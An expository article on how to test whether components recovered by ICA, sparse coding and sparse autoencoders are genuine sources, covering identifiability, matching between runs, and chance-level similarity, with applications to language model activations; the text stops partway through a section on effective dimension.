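# How to Test Whether a Recovered Signal Component Is a Genuine Source, and Which Tests Work for Language Models

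## Mixtures, sources and the methods that separate them

Blind source separation is the task of recovering hidden signals, called *sources*, from recordings that contain only mixtures of them, without knowing in advance what the signals are or how they mixed. For example, an electrode on the scalp picks up a weighted sum of the electrical activity of many brain areas, and the expression level of a gene may reflect several biological processes at once. A separation method computes a list of *components* from the recordings, and researchers hope that each component is one of the sources.

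A separation algorithm doesn't guarantee that the components it returns are genuine sources, and it will return components even from pure noise. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, noted that scientists often publish components without any validation. The fields that depend on these methods (brain recording, brain imaging, gene expression) have developed a series of checks in response.

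More recently, the same problem has come up in AI research. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece it reads, it computes long vectors of numbers, called *activations*, whose meanings nobody specified in advance. Researchers now break those vectors into components and want to know whether the model actually uses them. Some of the older tests also work for language models, but others require a physical source, such as a neuron or a muscle, that researchers can measure in another way.

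### Two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room in which two people speak at once while two microphones record. At any instant the microphones register

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two recorded values, s₁ and s₂ are the two voices, and each a is a weight that depends on how far a microphone stands from a speaker. (The model ignores echoes, delays and noise.) For any number of sources and sensors the same thing fits on one line:

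x = As

The vector x holds the measurements, the vector s holds the sources, and A is the mixing matrix, with one row per sensor and one column per source. Column i lists how strongly source i appears in each sensor. It is the source's direction in the space of measurements, and most methods of comparing components compare these columns.

If we knew A, we could invert it and recover the voices as s = Wx, where W is the inverse of A. But both A and s are unknown, and infinitely many pairs of them give the same recordings. Independent component analysis (ICA) addresses this by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. The voices of speakers who ignore each other are approximately independent.

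### Whitening, and the angle it leaves open

Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data. They subtract the mean, then apply a linear transform that makes the variables uncorrelated, each with variance one. This more than halves the number of unknowns in the mixing matrix, from n² to n(n−1)/2 for n sources, because the matrix that remains is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). With two microphones, one unknown angle remains instead of four unknown weights.

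Two independent sources with flat distributions fill a square when plotted against each other. Mixing skews the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square.

Correlation cannot determine the rotation, because white data stay white under every rotation. Hyvärinen gives an example of variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. The data take the values (−1,0), (1,0), (0,−1) and (0,1) with equal probability. The two variables are uncorrelated because both means are zero and the product x₁x₂ is zero at every point. But they are not independent, since x₁ = −1 forces x₂ = 0. The average of x₁²x₂² is 0, whereas independence would require it to equal the product of the averages of x₁² and x₂², which is ½ × ½ = ¼.

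Rotating the four points by 45 degrees moves them to the corners of a square, at (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four combinations of signs equally likely. The coordinates are now independent, like two separate coin flips. The correlation is zero both before and after the rotation.

The turn does change the shape of each coordinate's distribution. ICA measures how far that shape is from a Gaussian. One classical measure is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3, so it equals 0 for a Gaussian. With the four points rescaled to unit variance, each coordinate has kurtosis −1 in the original position, −2 after the 45-degree turn, and intermediate values at the angles between. A search for the most non-Gaussian coordinates therefore finds the independent ones.

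The central limit theorem explains why this works beyond the toy case. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Any output an algorithm forms from the recordings is a weighted sum of the sources, so it is least Gaussian when it contains only one source. The argument fails for Gaussian sources, because two of them form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. This is why non-Gaussianity is among the conditions for a unique solution.

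A few outliers can dominate kurtosis because it uses fourth powers, so ICA programs often use smoother measures. The programs also start from a random guess and improve it step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

The same method can be applied to language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected one million activation vectors per layer from each of three small models, scaled every vector to length one, then centred, whitened and rotated the data. The resulting directions were far more non-Gaussian than random directions. This confirms that the optimisation worked, but not that the directions are sources.

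### More directions than measurements

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as there are measured dimensions, so it cannot list every source when there are more sources than sensors. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) pointed out this limitation and also noted that the method cannot model noise separately.

Sparse coding removes the limit on the number of sources and, instead of independence, assumes that only a few sources are active at any one moment. Consider three directions in a plane: d₁ = (1,0), d₂ = (0,1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The point (2,2) equals 2d₁ + 2d₂, 2.83d₃, or any weighted average of the two, so the data alone don't determine which directions are active. A penalty on the sum of the weights favors 2.83d₃, which uses only one direction, because its weight is 2.83 while the weights in 2d₁ + 2d₂ sum to 4.

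Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this into an algorithm for images. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis patterns and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when activity spreads over many weights. The algorithm finds the weights for each image with the patterns held fixed, then adjusts the patterns slightly, averaging over many images. Olshausen and Field first tested it on artificial images built from known components (single pixels, gratings, overlapping oriented patches), and it recovered them. On photographs of natural scenery, whose true components were unknown, it produced small, localised, oriented patterns much like the ones that drive cells in the visual cortex.

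Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examines sets of patterns that are *overcomplete*, meaning they have more elements than the data have effective dimensions. A set of directions used this way is also called a *dictionary*.

### Why language models might need an overcomplete dictionary

A single neuron, one entry of a neural network's activation vector, often has no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's preferred explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for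 only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between these directions cause interference, which the network can tolerate as long as few features are active at once.

Superposition is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its parts varies. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that representations add. In a vision network, the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball come close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. This result doesn't establish that the features outnumber the dimensions. Neurons that respond to several features don't establish that either, because training can favour them even without crowding. Bricken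 and colleagues work through a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, where the prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two.

If superposition holds, an activation vector x is approximately a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. This is x = As again, with more columns in A than rows.

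### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing in the ordinary sense: it expands each activation vector into a much longer list, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the baseline design is

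z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector x with d entries, subtracts a learned offset b_pre, multiplies by a matrix W_enc with n rows, adds a second offset b_enc, and sets every negative result to zero (the function ReLU does only that). Each of the n entries of z is the activation of one *latent*. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's column in W_dec, its *decoder vector*, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

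L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, weighted by the constant λ. This is close to Olshausen and Field's cost function, but the SAE computes its activations in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point. Bricken and colleagues chose the single pass partly because it scales (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot access.

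The penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a variant that keeps the k largest latents, zeroes the rest, and trains on reconstruction error alone. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Neither version is trained on how a direction affects the model's later output, so those effects can still serve as a test.

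### Matching components between runs

Many of the checks compare two lists of components, but component 7 of one run need not correspond to component 7 of the next. The product As stays the same if you double a source and halve its column in A, reverse the sign of both, or swap two sources along with their columns. ICA users fix the scale by convention, giving every component variance one, but sign and order stay arbitrary. In an SAE, decoder vectors of length one usually fix the scale and nonnegative activations fix the sign, but the order is still arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's latents gives different-looking weights that compute the same function.

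Researchers pair components by similarity, measured either as the cosine between two directions u and v (u·v divided by the product of their lengths) or as the correlation between two components' activations on the same data. For ICA, the absolute value is the right choice because a component's sign is arbitrary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value for SAEs as well, which is a looser criterion because latents that point in opposite directions can count as similar.

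Suppose that run A gives three components, run B gives three, and the cosines are these:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Best-match scoring averages the largest value in each row (0.95, 0.90 and 0.40), which gives 0.75. It is simple, but here it matches B1 twice and B2 not at all. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison, since starting from run B and averaging the largest value in each column gives 0.73.

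One-to-one matching allows each component a single partner and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Three components allow six pairings, and the best is A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3, with a total of 2.15 and a mean of 0.72. A1 is not paired with its closest partner, B1, because A2 has no other good match. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, defines the best pairing π as the one that maximises the sum of C(k, π(k)) over all components k, where C is the table of cosines. Listing every pairing is infeasible for thousands of latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

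Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle, but when they compared two SAEs of about 32,000 latents each, it gave the same value as best match for the vast majority of latents. Best match is the natural choice when the lists differ greatly in length, as when Liu and Han looked up the nearest SAE latent for each ICA component. Most of those pairs overlapped moderately. In GPT-2 Small, a component that responds to the word "after" had a nearest latent at cosine 0.44, and that latent was the most active one on the component's top example. Another component's nearest latent had a cosine of 0.10 and was inactive on that component's top example.

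A high cosine shows only that two directions are similar. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends separately counting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the network's output.

### The checks in order

A researcher first states what the component is supposed to be and whether the data could settle that even in principle. The next step is to find the chance level, the score a test gives when there is nothing real to find. The researcher then reruns the analysis from a new random start or on resampled data to see whether the component comes back, and checks whether it also appears in separately collected data or a second model. A measurement made without the separation method, ideally of the source itself, can then confirm or contradict the match between component and source. The researcher can also remove or amplify the component and compare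 the result with what the claim implies. The last check is whether the component predicts something that played no part in fitting it.

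## What a component is claimed to be, and whether the data can settle it

People who call a component "genuine" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

### Sources with and without a physical counterpart

Spike sorting is the simplest case. An electrode in brain tissue picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of several neurons at once, and a sorting program tries to assign each spike to the neuron that produced it. The neurons existed before the recording, and because electrical potentials add, the recording follows the mixing rule x = As. The claim that a component is one neuron is therefore true or false, and a second electrode on the same neuron could show which. Potentials also add in electroencephalography (EEG), which records from the scalp, but the sources there are patches of active cortex, whose borders are vaguer than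 a cell's.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through the changes in blood flow that follow it, in many small volumes called voxels. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, treat the measurement as a sum of activity maps, each with its own time course. They note that the sum is only an approximation because strong signals saturate, but that it works remarkably well. They also see no physical reason why the maps of different activities should be statistically independent.

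Some components are claimed to track something without being a single physical source. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes recordings from the hippocampus of navigating rats. Each electrode senses many neurons, and researchers had largely regarded the combined signal as uninformative about the animal's location. Sparse coding of that signal produced components that were each active in one place and together covered the whole environment. Each component is claimed to track a place, though it need not be one neuron, and the evidence is a comparison of its activity with the rat's location.

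A language model computes its activations from the text by known arithmetic, and researchers can read every intermediate number, so the activations have no hidden physical cause. But researchers have not agreed on what a source would be.

Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active mostly on French text. A researcher might claim that the model's later layers read the latent's direction, meaning that their output depends on how much of it the activation vector contains. To test this, the researcher can remove the direction and see whether the model gets worse at predicting French. A different claim is that the latent tracks a factor in the text, in this case the language. To test that, the researcher can compare the latent's activations with the known languages of the texts. The weakest claim is that the direction belongs to one of several convenient codes, or ways of rebuilding activations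 from a few entries. Low reconstruction error and few active latents are enough to support this claim, and SAE training already optimises both.

One of these claims can be true of a direction while another is false. For example, a direction may separate French from English almost perfectly but have no effect on anything the model does later. A direction that strongly affects the model's predictions may match no property people have a name for.

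Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish recovering the true underlying concepts from agreement between training runs. Only agreement can be measured without access to those concepts. They argue that if two SAEs uncover different candidate mechanisms, at most one can be correct. That is right if each dictionary is supposed to be complete. But if a model has more features than either dictionary can hold, each SAE could recover a different part of them, and disagreement would show incompleteness rather than error.

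### When ICA has only one answer

A model is *identifiable* if, under its assumptions, the data permit only one decomposition apart from order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen lists three conditions that make ICA identifiable:

- The sources are statistically independent.
- The sources have non-Gaussian distributions.
- The mixing matrix is square and invertible, so there are as many sensors as sources and no sensor is redundant.

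The condition on distributions is slightly stricter than necessary. Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen (2024) explain in *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models* that the sources can still be recovered if one of them is Gaussian. If several are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian sources can be recovered, and only the Gaussian ones remain mixed with each other. For example, if four microphones record two voices and two Gaussian noise sources, each voice can be recovered, but the two noises can't be separated from each other.

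An algorithm may need stronger assumptions than the ICA model does. FOBI, for instance, finds the rotation from fourth moments and works only if every source has a different kurtosis. It therefore can't separate two sources with identical non-Gaussian distributions, even though their ICA solution is unique.

Checking whether the conditions hold is harder. Matteson and Tsay (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance*, point out that principal components exist for any data with finite variance, whereas independent components may not exist. They also note that checking an assumption about hidden sources requires estimates of those sources, which are reliable only if the assumption is true.

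They avoid this by making assumptions only about the recorded data. They search for the rotation that leaves the least dependence between components, then test whether the remaining dependence is larger than chance would produce. Their measure, distance covariance, is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects forms of dependence that correlation misses. Hallin and colleagues object that the result depends on the arbitrary order in which the components are numbered. They propose tests without that defect, which compare the components' joint distribution with the one independence would imply.

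If the data fail such a test, no linear transform can separate them into independent components, and a claim that the components are non-interacting processes is doubtful. If the data pass, independent components are plausible, but this doesn't show that a component is a particular neuron or speaker.

### When a sparse dictionary has only one answer

When there are more directions than dimensions, the mixing matrix isn't square, and uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Hillar and Sommer consider data in which every point is an exact sum of at most k directions out of m. They require that no two different codes with at most k active entries produce the same point, which they call the *spark condition*. This means that among any 2k directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. They also require enough varied examples. Under these conditions, any dictionary that reproduces the data with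 at most k active directions per point must be the original one, reordered and rescaled.

The proof is short when k = 1, because every data point is then a multiple of one direction. If a second dictionary also uses one direction per point, each original direction must be a multiple of some direction in the second. Two original directions can't both be multiples of the same one, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition excludes. So the two dictionaries match one to one.

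For k = 2, the data lie in planes, one for each pair of directions. The plane through directions 1 and 2 and the plane through directions 1 and 3 meet along direction 1. The general proof repeats this step, intersecting larger spaces to get smaller ones until only single directions remain. This recovers direction 1 only if it appears in more than one combination.

In an example of what happens otherwise, one dictionary has the directions a₁ = (1,0,0), a₂ = (0,1,0) and a₃ = (0,0,1), and a rival has b₁ = (2,1,0), b₂ = (1,2,0) and b₃ = (0,0,1). At most two directions may be active at once.

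| Data point | Code in dictionary a | Code in dictionary b |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3,0) | 3a₁ + 3a₂ | b₁ + b₂ |
| (4,5,0) | 4a₁ + 5a₂ | b₁ + 2b₂ |
| (5,4,0) | 5a₁ + 4a₂ | 2b₁ + b₂ |
| (0,0,2) | 2a₃ | 2b₃ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly, with the same number of active directions. More points of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them, because a₁ and a₂ always occur together, so the data determine only the plane they span.

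The usual penalty on the sum of the weights breaks the tie, but for a reason unrelated to how the data arose. With all directions scaled to length one, the weights for (4,5,0) sum to 9 in dictionary a and about 6.7 in dictionary b, so an SAE trained with that penalty would favour b even if a had generated the data.

Points that combine the directions in new ways can rule out alternatives. The point (5,0,2) is 5a₁ + 2a₃, but dictionary b needs all three of its directions to produce it, which eliminates b. A hybrid of a₁, b₂ and a₃ still fits all five points, but the point (0,3,1), which combines a₂ with a₃, eliminates it. Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees a unique answer with nine randomly drawn points, three for each pair of directions.

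In general, their theorem requires k + 1 random points for every possible set of k directions. Ten directions taken two at a time give 45 pairs, so 135 points are enough. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active at once would need about 10⁹⁸ points, so no text dataset will ever satisfy the theorem as stated. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments in which much less data was enough. The theorem also assumes data without noise, and it doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will reach the solution.

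A unique answer can still look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed 16 by 16 pixel patches of photographs to half their size. Sparse coding of the compressed patches gave a dictionary that looked like noise, but correlating each component's activity with the original patches recovered the familiar oriented patterns. The codes were correct, although anyone judging the dictionary by eye would have rejected it.

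### What "identifiable" means for a sparse autoencoder

Learning the right directions doesn't determine which of them are active. If a single dictionary contains a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, the point (4,5,0) has two codes with two active entries each. Nelson and colleagues use this construction to prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruction error yet activate different latents on the same input.

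They therefore call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data give approximately the same results for both decoder directions and latent activations, apart from order and sign. This is weaker than recovering true features, but they regard it as a prerequisite.

To guarantee it, they borrow a condition from the theory of sparse signals, the *restricted isometry property*:

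(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary, z is a sparse code, and δ is a small number. When the condition holds, the reconstruction Dz is about as long as the code itself, so two clearly different codes can't have nearly the same reconstruction. The combined dictionary above violates the condition badly, because the difference between the two codes for (4,5,0) is a nonzero code whose reconstruction is zero. The condition is stricter than the spark condition, which permits directions that almost coincide, and this strictness protects against noise.

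Nobody can check the property for every combination of latents in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only the combinations formed by joining the sets of latents that two inputs activate. Their main theorem is that if two SAEs both satisfy this approximate version and both reconstruct almost every input to within an error ε, their directions and activations must agree up to a discrepancy that shrinks to zero as ε does.

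The theorem also assumes that every latent appears in more than one active set and that no two latents always appear together, which rules out the situation of a₁ and a₂ in the table. Within each active set, the activation values must also vary in all k dimensions. After the paper was accepted, the team tried to write the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and found that its first version of this last assumption was too weak. The published correction uses a stronger one. The Lean version covers simplified statements without the probabilities.

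The result applies only to two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and it guarantees agreement only on the kind of data they were trained on. Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that they can't claim to recover a ground-truth process. The guarantee also weakens as reconstruction gets worse, and SAEs don't reconstruct real activations very well.

They tested four designs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 768-dimensional activations, 4,096 latents and 40 active latents per input. The baseline was TopK. AbsTopK lets activations be negative, so one latent can replace two opposite ones. iSAE adds a training penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the isometry condition. iSAE-ME also replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table gives average agreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Overlap is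 the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Reconstruction error (Pythia) | Cosine of matched directions (Pythia) | Overlap of active latents (Pythia) | Overlap of active latents (DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

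An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. Two AbsTopK runs share about 31, so allowing negative activations produced most of the gain in overlap on the language model. The isometry penalty improved the dictionary's measured conditioning, but overlap fell on Pythia and rose on DINOv2, a vision model. The multistep encoder reconstructed best, but its overlap was below the baseline's on both models.

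On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the same multistep design had an overlap of 0.997 and almost no reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap on real activations is mostly an optimisation problem, though they acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. We can't use the theory to tell which explanation is right, because real SAEs have errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on inputs of length one, which are far too large for the theory to guarantee close agreement.

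Better agreement also didn't make the latents better at tracking known concepts. All four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test of how well latents pick out concepts chosen in advance.

### Whether the assumptions have to hold

A component may still be genuine when an identifiability theorem's assumptions are false, because the theorem covers only the case where they are true. fMRI researchers argued about this for a long time because they used ICA widely while doubting that brain maps are independent.

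Daubechies and colleagues tested the two most popular ICA algorithms for fMRI, Infomax and FastICA. They built artificial activity maps on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each containing a box of active pixels on a noisy background. Boxes covering 15% and 20% of the grid are independent only if they overlap on exactly 3% of it. The researchers ran the algorithms on two mixtures of the maps to recover the originals.

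In one version of the experiment, both algorithms failed on independent maps with a 3% overlap. They succeeded when the researchers moved one box so that the two no longer touched, even though this made the maps dependent. When the boxes were small, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms succeed because the components are sparse.

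They then tested this on three people in a scanner, who watched two flashing wedges of a disk. Each wedge spanned 120 degrees. When the wedges overlap by 40 degrees, they are independent within the disk, because each covers one third of the other and one third of the disk. Separate runs with one wedge at a time provided reference maps. ICA did not do noticeably better with the independent arrangement than with the others. It usually did better when the analysis covered the whole brain, where the active regions are a smaller share, than when it covered only the region that responds to the disk.

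A reanalysis of an older experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants had looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes, which evoke heavily overlapping patterns of brain activity. After grouping the data by category, Daubechies and colleagues could identify the category from the ICA maps 89% of the time with Infomax and 82% with FastICA, compared with 96% in the original, non-blind analysis. They consider the independence assumption "surely violated" here, but the maps still carried information about the category.

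Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that Infomax and FastICA failed in the box experiments because the sources had the wrong distribution for the algorithms' standard settings. Those settings are designed for values with one peak and heavy tails. A source in ICA is the whole map, including the background. With medium and large boxes, the pixel values of a whole map have two peaks and a kurtosis near zero, close to that of a Gaussian.

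To show this, Calhoun and colleagues generated independent sources with the same distributions and ran each algorithm on 100 random mixtures. They added a case with a box so large that nearly all pixels were active, which made the map almost as far from sparse as possible. Its kurtosis was about 5.6, and Infomax and FastICA separated it better than any other case. ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that doesn't assume a particular shape for the source distribution, separated all four cases well.

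This is a convincing account of why the algorithms failed on the medium and large boxes. The very large box is weaker evidence against sparsity than it looks, because a map with nearly every pixel active is also one in which a few pixels differ from all the rest. It counts as dense only if you measure from the background level, and Calhoun and colleagues show that the measure of sparsity changes with the choice of zero point. Their sources were independent in every case, so the simulations can't show that ICA needs independence. They also didn't reanalyse the wedge experiment.

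The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A signal that is usually near zero and occasionally large has heavy tails, so it is both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen notes that ICA often maximises a smoothed version of −|u|, summed over the component values u. This is nearly the same as minimising the sum of absolute values, which is the penalty in sparse coding. Daubechies and colleagues make the same connection in their discussion. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA can separate sources that aren't strictly independent, adding that specialists already knew this.

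Hyvärinen writes that testing the components for independence is "not very relevant" for validating ICA, because the method often estimates the decomposition well even when the components are far from independent. What matters is whether the components correspond to something real in the data. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, however, describes ICA as effective when its independence assumptions are satisfied.

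Which view is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that two components are separate processes that don't influence each other, dependence between them is direct evidence against it. If the claim is only that a map shows where the brain responds to a wedge, dependence between maps hardly matters, and a run with that wedge alone is a far better test.

Similarly, SAEs leave part of every activation vector unexplained, so they never meet Hillar and Sommer's conditions exactly. A good fit therefore can't rule out a rival dictionary like b in the table, though failing the conditions doesn't by itself make any latent wrong. Support for the French latent has to come from the text it responds to or from how the model behaves without it.

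## Setting the chance level

Evidence about a component is usually a score, such as a cosine of 0.5 with a component from another person's brain, or 90% accuracy in predicting when a latent is active. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know its chance level. This is rarely zero, and it depends on the size of the dataset, the number of components and how freely the method could adapt to the data.

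### Sources made from too little data

ICA looks for outputs with strongly non-Gaussian distributions, and when samples are scarce it can always find some. Suppose two sensors record only two time points. Sensor 1 reads 3 and then 1, and sensor 2 reads 1 and then 2. The weighted sum 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂ equals 1 at the first time point and 0 at the second, while −0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ equals 0 and then 1. Each output looks like a source that was active at exactly one moment, but the readings were arbitrary. Almost any other four numbers would give the same two outputs with different weights. The same happens with 500 sensors and 500 time points, because each output has 500 adjustable weights and only 500 values to match.

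An algorithm that maximises non-Gaussianity will select these outputs over real sources. A signal that is flat except for one spike in 500 samples has an excess kurtosis of about 495. The Laplace distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed signals, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, called this problem overlearning and demonstrated it on artificial signals and on recordings of the brain's magnetic field. They found spikes when there were too few samples or a lot of noise, and smooth bumps when the signals had most of their power at low frequencies, as many natural signals do. Slow signals contain less information than their length suggests. If a signal holds each value for ten time points, 500 time points give only 50 separate values. Särelä and Vigário argued that the strict ICA model can't solve the bump problem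 and that the analysis has to include more knowledge about the data.

A common precaution is to reduce the number of dimensions before running ICA, which leaves the algorithm fewer weights to adjust. However, discarding dimensions may also remove a weak source.

*Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows that the problem extends to other methods that search for interesting directions in data. With few samples and many dimensions, such a search may find apparent structure with no statistical significance, whichever measure of "interesting" it uses, unless it is restricted to directions that involve only a few of the variables. If the number of dimensions is a vanishing fraction of the number of samples, every direction in Gaussian noise looks Gaussian, so the problem disappears.

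Gaussian sources cause a related problem. ICA can't separate them from each other, but it still returns a full list of components. *How Many Separable Sources?* points out that random fluctuations in the sample then determine how ICA divides the Gaussian part of the data. At the sample sizes typical of brain imaging and gene expression studies, the same may happen to sources that are only slightly non-Gaussian.

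A fair null for non-Gaussianity comes from running the same algorithm on Gaussian noise with the same number of samples and dimensions. Liu and Han's comparison with random directions is easier to pass, because even in pure noise an optimised direction looks more non-Gaussian than a random one. This probably matters little in their case, since they had about 1,300 samples for each of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

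### How similar two random components are

Hyvärinen proposed a chance level for the similarity of components from two analyses. The null hypothesis is that the first stage of ICA, whitening, worked, but the second stage, rotation, was completely random.

*Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) says this could happen when researchers compare people because the algorithm may have failed and returned an arbitrary rotation, or because the two brains may have nothing in common.

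Let u be the direction of a component from the first analysis and v the direction of one from the second, both of length one in n dimensions. Under the null hypothesis each is equally likely to point anywhere. We can choose the axes so that v lies along the first one, and then the cosine between u and v is simply the first coordinate of u. To draw a random direction, draw n independent Gaussian numbers g₁, …, gₙ and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives

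cos² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

A ratio of this form follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. Its average is 1/n, because the n squared coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average. The typical size of a chance cosine is therefore about 1/√n, or 0.16 in 40 dimensions.

Suppose two people's data each yield 40 components in 40 dimensions. A random pair of components has a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value with probability 0.0009. There are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, so we should expect one or two matches by chance. To keep the probability of even one false match below 5%, we have to raise the threshold to about 0.60.

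The result is very sensitive to the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Probability that a random pair reaches 0.5 | Expected false matches among 1,600 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.117 | 188 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 34 |
| 40 | 0.0009 | 1.4 |

### Counting the dimensions that matter

Real data often behave as if they had fewer dimensions than measurements. An fMRI scan has a great many voxels, but neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. Brain maps therefore consist of smooth patches, and two unrelated maps will overlap more than two random lists of numbers of the same length. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar warn that treating the voxels as independent would underestimate the similarity that arises by chance.

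They handle this by estimating an *effective dimension* from the similarities themselves:

ñ = 1 / (average of γ²)

Here γ is the similarity between two components from different people, and the average is over all such pairs. Because the average squared cosine is 1/n, the formula estimates n as the reciprocal of the average squared similarity. For example, if the average squared similarity is 0.05, the data behave as if they had 20 dimensions, and the chance distribution becomes Beta(1/2, 19/2).

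Setting the chance level doesn't require applying many random rotations to the components and recording the resulting similarities, because rotations don't change the sum of the squared similarities or, therefore, their average. The Beta distribution is exact for random directions but only approximate for brain maps. Genuine matches also raise the average, which lowers the estimated dimension and makes the test stricter than necessary.

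Hyvärinen and Ramkumar simulated fMRI data using maps of only 25 by 25 pixels. Real scans have many more voxels, but these maps had about the same effective dimension.

### The best match among thousands

A dictionary for a language model may contain tens of thousands of directions, and researchers usually report the best match for each one. The best of many random cosines is much larger than a typical one. If each random cosine is below c with probability p, and the N cosines are independent, then all of them are below c with probability pᴺ. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar use this approximation to judge the largest similarity between a component and another person's components.

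In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036 in magnitude. The best match to a given direction among 16,384 random ones has a cosine of about 0.14, or about 0.15 if we take absolute values.

We can use this to check the agreement between SAEs that Nelson and colleagues reported in the previous section. Their dictionaries had 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, for which the best random match is about 0.13. Two TopK runs had an average cosine of 0.813, which is far above chance. Their overlap score needs a different null. If each SAE activated 40 latents at random out of 4,096, two SAEs would share 0.4 latents on average, and the overlap would be about 0.005. The measured overlap was 0.398. (Some latents are active much more often than others, so the true chance level is higher than 0.005.)

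These calculations assume that random directions are spread evenly, but a language model's activations aren't. Some directions in activation space have far more variance than others, and a dictionary that follows the data will crowd into them. For random vectors drawn to match the data, the effective dimension is approximately

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

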